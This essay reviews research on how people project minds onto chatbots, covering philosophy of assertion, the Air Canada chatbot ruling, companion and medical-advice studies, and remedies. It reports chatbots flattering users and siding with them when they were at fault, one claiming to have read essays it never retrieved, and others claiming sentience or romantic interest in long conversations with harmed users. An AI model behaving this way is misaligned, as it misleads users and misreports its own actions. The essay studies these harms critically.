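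The word "her" is a harder case because it could refer to any woman. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention decides which one. Stone and Stojnić think the conventions of language decide, by picking out the most prominent suitable person in the conversation. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers tend to hear a mistake about Reagan's sex, even though Thatcher would be the sensible choice. If "her" referred to whomever the speaker had in mind, readers should have no trouble with the sentence. This is one example in a long dispute, and Stone and Stojnić themselves call the opposing view dominant. If they are right, "her" in the chatbot's reply refers to the sister because the user has just mentioned her, and the user does not have to supply the referent.

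The words "I think" raise a different problem. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it and told her it was reading every word. Critics can call these statements false only if the statements mean something. By the same reasoning, "I think you should be honest with her" is meaningful, and it makes two claims. If the chatbot has no thoughts, "I think" is false, but it may still be true that the user should be honest with her sister.

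This is a good reason to reject the idea that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's words. It does not show that there is an adviser, because Stone and Stojnić distinguish between a sentence that means something and a system that means something by it. In their example of the doctor's message, the nurse received an instruction and could follow it, but the doctor had not meant to instruct the nurse to do anything. A user can likewise follow the recommendation in a chatbot's reply when nobody has advised her. Unlike the user, the nurse knows whom to hold responsible if the test turns out to have been a mistake.

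### Air Canada's chatbot

An airline's spokesperson can commit the airline to a fare without having a personal opinion about it. Some philosophers apply this idea to machines. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) point out that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions", which are assertions made on a human agent's behalf. The speaker of a chatbot's words would then be that human agent rather than the chatbot.

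Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and did not get the reduction.

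In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

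It is doubtful that Air Canada made an assertion through its chatbot, because nobody at the airline had decided to tell customers what the chatbot said, and the airline's actual policy was the reverse. Stone and Stojnić raise the same difficulty for proxy accounts in general. Unlike the designers of an automatic sign at a railway station, who decide what it will tell passengers, a chatbot's designers do not choose the content of each reply.

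The tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone had asserted anything. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them inaccurate or misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone intended to say what the chatbot said. Air Canada was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case therefore shows that a company can be responsible for words that nobody meant, but it gives less support to the idea that the company itself said those words.

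A German case fits the proxy account better. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, which sells beauty treatments, described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The site itself had never claimed this, according to the judgment published on the website of the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's responses as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and allowed an appeal because the question was new.

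Even so, a legal rule can treat words as a company's own to protect consumers, whether or not the company asserted them. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law similarly prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

Both cases concerned matters on which the company could speak with authority, namely its own fares and directors. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot has no position on the user's sister. It may have trained the model to favour honesty, and it is responsible for that choice much as the author of a self-help book is responsible for a chapter on honesty. But nobody at the company considered this loan. If a proxy needs someone to speak for, the proxy account fits the airline case but implies that the user asking about the sister has no adviser.

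*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that naming a company as the responsible party is not enough, because the commitments people make in speech hold between particular speakers. If a friend tells the user to be honest, she can ask why he thinks she wouldn't be, and he owes her an answer. If a chatbot tells her the same thing, the company could compensate her for a loss, but its staff could not answer that question because they had never thought about her.

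### Predicting a chatbot by its goals

Other philosophers reject the premise that a language model means nothing by its words. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend their "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and offers suggestions because of what it believes and wants. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be.

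Stone and Stojnić also give reasons to doubt that such intentions exist. Training rewards particular texts, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours those that convey one message over those that convey another. The rewards reflect what crowd workers like on average, not the individual user's state of mind. Finally, a person who forms an intention commits to a course of action and stops considering alternatives, whereas a system that always picks the highest-scoring option need not commit to any.

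These arguments are more about what training rewards than what the trained model does. A chatbot in use ordinarily samples from its own probabilities, without a reward model to score its options. Researchers have found that some models plan their rhyming couplets, which is at least a small step towards commitment. This planning is far from an intention to help someone with her family, but it shows why the training method alone cannot settle the question.

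The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way. They can't calculate the next move from the circuits in time, but they can predict that the computer will try to save its queen. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, the system has beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

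On this view, the user is not simply mistaken if she says the chatbot wants her to be honest, as long as saying so helps her predict what it will write. But she could have identified the wrong goal, for example if the chatbot is better described as wanting her approval.

| What she writes next | If it wants her to be honest | If it wants her approval |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll tell her tonight" | It encourages her | It encourages her |
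| "I'd rather say I've lost my job" | It argues against the lie | It helps with the story |

After the first message, the two attributions predict the same reply. Their predictions differ only after the second, so a user who never proposes anything dishonest will not find out which attribution is better. The intentional stance therefore gives users a way to correct what they have read into the chatbot. Chalmers's notion of a quasi-desire keeps Dennett's test but leaves open whether a system that passes it has a real desire.

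Being able to predict a system's behaviour does not show that it has duties to anyone. A chess program reliably defends its king, but it has no duty to give its opponent a good game. A solicitor who has neglected clients for years still has a duty to the next one, even though nobody would expect the solicitor to fulfil it. Duties come from promises, professions and laws, so accurate prediction cannot reveal them. The mutual responsiveness that Banks calls reciprocity also cannot create a duty by itself.

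Concern is harder to separate from prediction because it affects what people do. Dennett could say that a system has concern for the user if its behaviour fits that description in enough different situations, including some where helping her conflicts with its other goals. A friend, for example, shows concern by lending money he had saved for a holiday. A chatbot seldom faces such a choice, so users rarely see behaviour that would distinguish a caring adviser from a trained imitator.

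### Advice as make-believe

Users may be playing a game of make-believe rather than forming beliefs about an adviser, as Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. He assumes that chatbot output is literally meaningless because nobody intended it, but holds that it has meaning within the game. Fictionalism is about what the user does, unlike Shanahan's idea of role play, which is about the model.

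The theory comes from Kendall Walton's work on art. A prop is an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. An actor who plays Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience should then imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. A chatbot's reply can likewise be a prop. The user imagines that someone has advised her to be honest, and the words on the screen limit what advice she can imagine within the game.

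Mallory uses this to defend Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked to be alone with ELIZA, against the charge of delusion. Mallory argues that if the secretary had really believed the program was a person, she should also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. She more likely wanted privacy, as a theatregoer might while crying over a character's death.

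Some fictionalists add that people can pretend without deciding to, as when they say "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout that thanks them. They also compare chatbots with characters in a television series, whose lives viewers imagine continuing between episodes. If the user pictures the chatbot hoping all week for good news about her sister, she may be imagining its life between conversations in the same way.

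However, users often act on a chatbot's advice in earnest. The user with the sister refused the loan, and Moffatt paid for two flights, whereas people who weep for Caesar do not call an ambulance. Mallory answers that people also use make-believe to learn about the world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and can then find the real town. Similarly, he thinks people pretend to ask a pocket calculator a question and get an answer, and they can trust the result because the numbers on the display reliably correspond to correct sums. People can play the same kind of game with a Ouija board, but its messages do not reliably correspond to anything.

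This reply works well for arithmetic and for the starting time of a film, but it is less clear what "be honest with her" corresponds to. The chatbot's answer may be a fair guide to what people usually say about such situations, because the model learned from their writing and raters judged its output. The user would then have learned about common opinion, which may or may not suit her sister.

The calculator example also suggests that make-believe may be unnecessary. A shopper can read a total off the display without imagining that anyone said it. Moffatt could have read the chatbot's reply as a statement of the airline's rules, as one reads a timetable. Users can take the words at face value without thinking about a speaker, so they need not be either pretending or suffering from a mass delusion, as Mallory argues they must. This is possible only if the words have a literal meaning, as Stone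 and Stojnić maintain. A fictionalist could also accept that they do and say that only the adviser is make-believe.

If people can pretend without knowing it, we need a way to tell pretence from belief, and one way is to see how they react to the truth. Garfinkel's students were chagrined to learn that their counsellor's answers were random, so they had not been playing along. Someone could tell a chatbot user that the model ordinarily computes nothing about her between her messages. If she says "of course", she was probably pretending, and if she feels betrayed, she probably believed that someone was there. Mallory accepts that some users hold such false beliefs. Others may never have considered the matter, in which case neither description fits them well.

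### Proofs and personal advice

Meaning, truth, assertion and advice depend on different things. The table compares the airline chatbot's reply with the one about the sister.

| | What it depends on | "Apply within 90 days" | "You should be honest with her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The history and conventions of the words | Has its ordinary meaning | Has its ordinary meaning |
| Truth | How things are | False, given the airline's policy | Depends on the sisters' situation and on what is right |
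| Assertion | Someone who stands behind the claim | The tribunal held Air Canada responsible | No obvious candidate |
| Advice, as an act | Someone who means to guide this person | No one at the airline | Perhaps only someone the user imagines |

Even the decision about Moffatt's tickets contains a claim whose truth doesn't depend on who makes it. The tribunal lists the two fares as C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but it gives the total as C$1,630.36. By its own method, the damages should have been ten dollars higher. Anyone can check this, and it would be just as true if a chatbot had pointed it out. But the tribunal's order for C$650.88 had legal force because a tribunal had issued it.

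Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of text that a reader can assess by following its steps, without knowing anything about its author or trusting them. Suppose a chatbot writes a proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

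A formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, which test every step against fixed rules of logic and would accept the same symbols from a student. The proof is correct whether or not Claude understood it, wanted to solve the problem or meant anything by the words. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

No program can check the reply about the sister in this way. Whether it is right depends on things outside the text, such as how much the user has saved and how her sister takes a refusal. It may also depend on how the user weighs honesty against peace in the family. Even after telling the truth, the user cannot see what would have happened if she had made an excuse.

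Some parts of personal advice can be checked like any other claim. If the chatbot had added that a written agreement would help her recover the money, a lawyer could check that regardless of who wrote it. For the rest of the advice, she needs someone who knows her and her sister, or at least asks about them, and who will reconsider if the facts turn out to be different. It also helps if that person has to answer to her when the advice goes wrong.

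## Effects on trust and reliance, and what changes them

The user who asks a chatbot about her sister may come to trust it, and may also rely on it by doing what it recommends. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people can have either without the other. Neither is harmful in itself. Reliance goes wrong when someone follows bad advice or ignores good advice, or when talking to the chatbot takes the place of something better.

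Projective inference might cause such harm. A user who imagines the chatbot as a wise adviser may follow a recommendation she would have questioned in a leaflet. But projection could also accompany harm without causing it. Someone who badly wants company might see the chatbot as more of a friend and, for the same reason, become less happy with the friends they have. Or the chatbot's behaviour could cause the harm, whatever the user imagines. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what users project and see whether the harm changes too, which few have done.

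### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did their task for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. Seventy-eight people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group completed the study.

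The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with one's friendships, family and community) or how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, while 62% of the players had kept playing.

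With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. Its participants were also paid to chat for ten minutes a day, so they may have little in common with people who seek out a companion chatbot and talk to it for hours.

Guingrich and Graziano then asked whether anthropomorphism was a mediator, meaning a step in a causal chain. In their proposed chain, a desire to connect with others leads people to see more of a mind in the chatbot, which increases the effect of the chats on their relationships. The strength of the whole path is the product of the strengths of its two links.

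| Link | Chatbot group | Word-game group |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect → anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Anthropomorphism → reported social impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Both links multiplied | 0.16 | 0.02 |

In the chatbot group, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the total association between the desire to connect and the reported impact. It did not link loneliness to impact in the same way, because lonelier participants did not anthropomorphise Replika more than others did.

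The calculation assumes that anthropomorphism increased the chatbot's social impact, so it can't confirm it. The researchers randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but not to levels of anthropomorphism. People rated the chatbot's mind and its impact in the same surveys, so someone who thought Replika had helped at home might have credited it with more of a mind as a result. Participants who saw something human in a word game also reported that it had more effect on their social lives, and this link was as strong as it was for the chatbot, so some people may simply give high ratings to everything.

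The anthropomorphism score also mixes what users project onto the chatbot with what it actually does. Its 22 items cover whether the chatbot can feel pain and love, but also whether it can remember and how responsive it is. A user who rates Replika as highly responsive may just be describing how the app behaves.

Even if the chain is real, it does not lead to harm in this study. Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more were more likely to say it had helped their relationships (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), and anthropomorphism was not significantly related to their social health scores.

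Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a study by Fang and colleagues in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked to it for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. These associations were small. Because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, loneliness may have led to longer conversations as easily as the reverse.

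### Crediting a chatbot with intelligence or with feelings

Maeda and Quan-Haase expected the trust that comes with a social role to be a feeling of safety, which suggests that users who sense feelings in a chatbot should trust it most. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested a related idea by measuring how people used advice. Their 410 American participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its quality.

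When ChatGPT's advice conflicted with participants' answers, they switched 58% of the time. In a separate task, they rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice considerably more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often.

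People who considered ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, but Colombatto and colleagues found strong evidence against a positive correlation between attributing consciousness to it and taking its advice. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that seeing ChatGPT as conscious made people rely on it more in this task.

The advice was right about 62% of the time, the same as the participants' own first answers, so following it barely changed their accuracy. The study is also correlational, and its task, comparing the populations of two countries, doesn't call for a sympathetic adviser. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. Someone asking about her sister may want an adviser who knows what guilt feels like, but no experiment of this kind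 has tested whether believing that a chatbot does would make her more likely to follow its advice.

### Good models, poor consultations

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared what models can do alone with what people achieve with their help. In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

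The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they received the full scenario directly, but did so less often when a participant described the problem.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% |

The participants did much worse than the models they had consulted. Fewer than 35% of their final answers named a relevant condition, so participants must have left out a condition the model had mentioned in at least about half of the conversations where it mentioned one. Participants without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as those with one. All the groups chose the correct course of action about equally often, around 43% of the time.

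The transcripts mostly show poor communication in both directions, rather than too much trust in the chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct. They did not trust the chatbot blindly, since they left out a good part of its list, but the conditions they kept were only slightly more likely to be correct than the ones it had suggested.

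Two of the 30 participants do seem to have judged the advice by the adviser they imagined. They treated the model as human-like when justifying their decisions, with remarks such as "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant instead withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

Projection could also have contributed to the incomplete messages, though the trial did not measure this. A patient can give a doctor a rough account because the doctor will ask about the rest. Lumley (2026) points out in *Medical chatbots* that learning which questions to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training, and that chatbots cannot yet do this well enough. He describes two participants given the same scenario, a kind of stroke that causes a sudden, severe headache. One stressed how suddenly it had started, and the model advised calling an ambulance. The other didn't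 mention this and was advised to lie down in a dark room. Users who expect a chatbot to question them as a doctor would will leave things out, and those details will stay missing if the chatbot seldom asks questions. Researchers could test this by describing the same chatbot to some people as a doctor and to others as a search tool, then counting the symptoms each group reports.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones have far more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues doubt that knowledge alone will close the gap, since the three models could already give most of the right answers. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Part of the problem therefore lies in how real people describe symptoms and choose between suggestions, and a more capable model would have to draw the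 information out of them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike medical scenarios, where doctors can agree on a right answer, personal quarrels seldom have one, so it is harder to notice when an adviser simply agrees with whoever is asking. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and validate users sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint reports that when a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases on average.

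The preprint also reports two experiments on the effects of such advice. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a single reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

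| Change with the sycophantic version, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

The experiment with imagined disputes bears directly on projection because it also varied the style of the replies. Some were machine-like, while others gave the same content in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly style did not change how right people thought they were, but it had a modest effect on moral trust, the belief that the model has integrity and means well. Judging by the regression figures, friendly wording increased moral trust by about 0.4 points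 on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply found the user at fault, but brought no such gain when it took the user's side. Agreeing with the user may already have raised moral trust as much as a warm tone would.

The content of the reply therefore shifted people's judgement of the dispute, whether or not its style was human-like. This supports the explanation that the system's own behaviour causes the harm. Projection may still have contributed, since a reader can imagine an impartial adviser behind a plainly worded reply. Participants called the sycophantic version "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other version. A user who thinks a neutral third party has considered both sides has more reason to accept a verdict in her favour than one who knows that the system tends to agree with people. Cheng and colleagues suggest making sycophancy visible to users, and an experiment that did so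 could measure how much of the effect depends on believing the system is neutral.

Both experiments measured opinions and intentions straight afterward, so it is unclear whether anyone later failed to apologise. People who discussed their own conflicts received replies from a model that either supported them or condemned what they had done, and no group received balanced advice. Some of the gap may come from the condemning replies making people doubt themselves, perhaps wrongly, since the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts.

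In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They classified about 16% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and about 21% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. Like Claudia's confession to Dawkins, these claims of sentience were enacted in the chatbots' own messages, so users who believed them had not invented them.

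Such claims, along with declarations of romantic interest, were more common in longer conversations. They may have kept people talking, or people who talk for a long time may eventually bring up such subjects. Moore and colleagues studied people for whom something had already gone wrong, so we cannot tell from the logs how often this happens to users in general or whether the same people would have developed delusions anyway.

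Courts may soon have to consider similar questions. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The main allegation is about what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, so a court can examine it without deciding how much any user projected.

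### Attachment, addiction and ordinary liking

Lawsuits and news reports often describe heavy users as attached or addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that compared these terms with what researchers had measured. In psychology, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on their support to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. A user may enjoy telling a chatbot about her sister every evening, but that enjoyment alone meets none of these conditions. Problematic use requires a loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm.

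The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. The survey shows that the support mattered to lonely people, but not that they had lost control of their chatbot use.

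Failing to find proof of attachment does not show that attachment is absent, since a study that doesn't measure distress at separation cannot detect it. The review is also limited because the detailed records of its original search were lost, it does not cover every relevant study, and two of its 12 studies had not been peer reviewed.

Other researchers speak more readily of addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist role play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Judging by the names, only companionship depends on seeing the chatbot as someone who cares. A person can spend too many nights writing a fantasy story with a chatbot, or asking it one question after another, while treating it purely as a tool.

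*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes reports of people feeling "incompleteness" when they cannot reach their AI systems. This feeling may reflect distress at separation or the loss of a useful tool. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is needing a tool to get things done. It also describes an earlier review of 37 studies that named anthropomorphism and emotional projection among the factors behind pseudosocial bonds, and a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found chatbot use and loneliness were associated in both directions.

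The best evidence that projection matters for trust and reliance concerns particular users. Dolan describes a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, especially if they tended to see AI as human-like. This is a correlation, but it suggests why trials with broad samples find little effect. An effect confined to a few anxious users would almost disappear in the average.

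### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot harms someone also depends on what they would have done without it, as Ben M. Tappin argues in the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. Suppose a user's willingness to make peace with her sister would be 4 out of 7 after talking to a chatbot, 5 after talking to a frank colleague, and 3 after talking to a loyal friend who thinks poorly of the sister. The chatbot lowers her willingness by one point if it replaces the colleague and raises it by one if it replaces the friend.

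Tappin applies this to the research on sycophancy. The human judgements that chatbots were compared with came mainly from strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings. Spouses and friends may agree with people as much as chatbots do, or more. The experiments show that a sycophantic model has worse effects than one told to condemn the user, but not that it has worse effects than the conversations it replaces.

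Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have reduced loneliness more.

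By this standard, the medical trial is the most informative of the main experiments, because its comparison group did what people normally do at home. Guingrich and Graziano's word games are a reasonable stand-in for ten idle minutes, but not for a call to a friend. The alternative can also change over time. Tappin notes that once chatbots are everywhere, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to one.

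Tappin's argument has a limit in serious cases. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person, the fact that someone else might have done the same does not excuse the company that built it. Comparing the chatbot with alternatives measures its overall effect on people, but responsibility also depends on what the company could have foreseen and prevented.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. This protects anyone who would otherwise think a person wrote the replies, and the label experiments show that people find replies less empathetic when they know an AI wrote them. But most chatbot users already know, so a notice saying "I am an AI" gives them no new information, and it doesn't help them identify which advice to doubt.

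More specific disclosures might do more, such as telling users that a chatbot tends to agree with people or what instructions its system prompt contains. When Yun and colleagues revealed Day's hidden instructions, some participants changed their view of it considerably, while others were indifferent. Nobody has shown that such information leads people to make better decisions. Users could also easily start dismissing a warning that repeats in every conversation.

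Developers can also make the wording less human-like. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, wrote seven rules for a chatbot that helps programmers, which forbid first-person pronouns, expressions of emotion, hedges such as "it seems", stated preferences, references to earlier remarks, conversational phrasing and pleasantries. Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4 the rules as a system prompt and compared its output with the default in 780 short conversations about software. With the rules, human-like expressions fell from 1,233 to 33.

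The replies were also about half as long, which alone would have removed many such expressions. But the rate per thousand words still fell by about 95%, from about 6 to 0.3. This shows that a developer can change a model's style with a page of instructions. However, the rules banned the same kinds of expression that Miller then counted, and Miller did not check whether the shorter replies were as useful.

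Miller defends the rules by arguing that "I've fixed the bug" implies that someone has checked the result, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the programmer to check it. This is plausible for software, but no users took part, so it is unknown whether programmers would check more. There is some reason to doubt that the rules would help with personal advice, because the machine-like replies in the sycophancy experiment influenced people's judgement just as the friendly ones did. Removing "I think" also doesn't correct the advice itself if a chatbot wrongly tells a user that her sister is to blame.

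Critics also object to writing that says an AI model "thinks" or "hallucinates". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on 815 American participants. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, either with human-like descriptions or with those descriptions edited out. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

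The wording made no substantial difference. A separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI did change their views, so the method could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that human-like language might have an effect after years of exposure. They also measured opinions about AI in general, not whether people would follow a chatbot's advice.

In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a brief introduction changed how people saw a chatbot by making a claim about its motives. Hou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary, so the two results don't conflict. What people hear about a particular system's motives seems to matter more than whether a journalist writes "thinks" or "computes", so advertising a chatbot as a caring friend probably encourages projection more than a careless verb does.

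A chatbot could also refuse certain roles. The models that Ayad and Mitra tested never told users that a language model cannot judge who was wrong in a quarrel, but a developer could train one to say so. There is little direct evidence on how refusals would affect users, because the effect depends on where people go next. In the medical trial, people without an assigned model were more likely to name a relevant condition and chose a response about equally well. If those three models had refused to help, their users might have lost nothing by using a search engine instead. Someone who wants to talk about a family quarrel in the middle of the night may have no one else to talk to.

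A chatbot can decline a role and still help the user. It can discuss grief without presenting itself as a licensed therapist, and it can write a love story without telling the user that it is in love with them. Based on the chat logs, such limits seem worth testing, especially late in long conversations.

| Remedy | What researchers have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an AI | Replies seem less empathetic | Better decisions by people who already know |
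| Less human-like wording | Rules can remove most human-like expressions | More checking, or resistance to bad advice |
| Changes in how writers describe AI | No substantial effect after one reading | Effects of long exposure |
| Refusal of certain roles | Little direct evidence | Whether people then find better help |

The studies of advice suggest changing what the chatbot contributes, which would not depend on users projecting less. A medical chatbot could ask about the onset of a headache before suggesting a cause, and a chatbot giving advice about a quarrel could bring up the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often than non-sycophantic ones did. The drawback of such changes is that people preferred the sycophantic version and were more likely to come back to it.

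### Who should act

Developers who train a model on users' ratings will tend to reward agreement, and a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose customers to one that does not, which is a reason to look beyond the user and the chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark (2025) argue that a chatbot's human-likeness invites social treatment because many people, across development, design, use, culture and institutions, together "animate" it into a social agent. An affordance is something an object lets or invites people to do, as a handle invites pulling. After analysing cases in which AI companions led to severe harms, including suicide, they conclude that current responses overlook this network of people and institutions and that governance should be distributed across it.

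This extends Stark's list of ChatGPT's animators into an argument about responsibility. It fits the evidence that different people control different causes. Developers decide which replies to reward, designers decide whether an app calls itself a friend, and hospitals or schools decide whether to give patients or pupils a chatbot, all choices that users can do little about.

Distributed responsibility can also let each party excuse itself by blaming the others. It works better if each has a specific duty that someone can check. For example, a developer might have to measure sycophancy before release, and a hospital might have to test a chatbot with real patients, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Maeda and Stark acknowledge that unequal power is an obstacle. A company that can change a chatbot overnight has far more control over the outcome than its users do, and should carry more of the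 responsibility.

Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, are more critical of the companies' own efforts. They object to a "safety" narrative in which harms are malfunctions or user errors, to be remedied by technical adjustments or disclosures. In their view, human-like features also keep people engaged so that companies can extract more value from the conversations. They see harm as an intensified form of the intended use that compounds as attachment grows, which they call "harm creep". They use "safety theater" to describe measures that shift responsibility to users and may make things worse, because users become attached more easily to a kinder, better-behaved personality. They call for external monitoring, limits on the incentive to extract value, and safety measures that account for harm creep.

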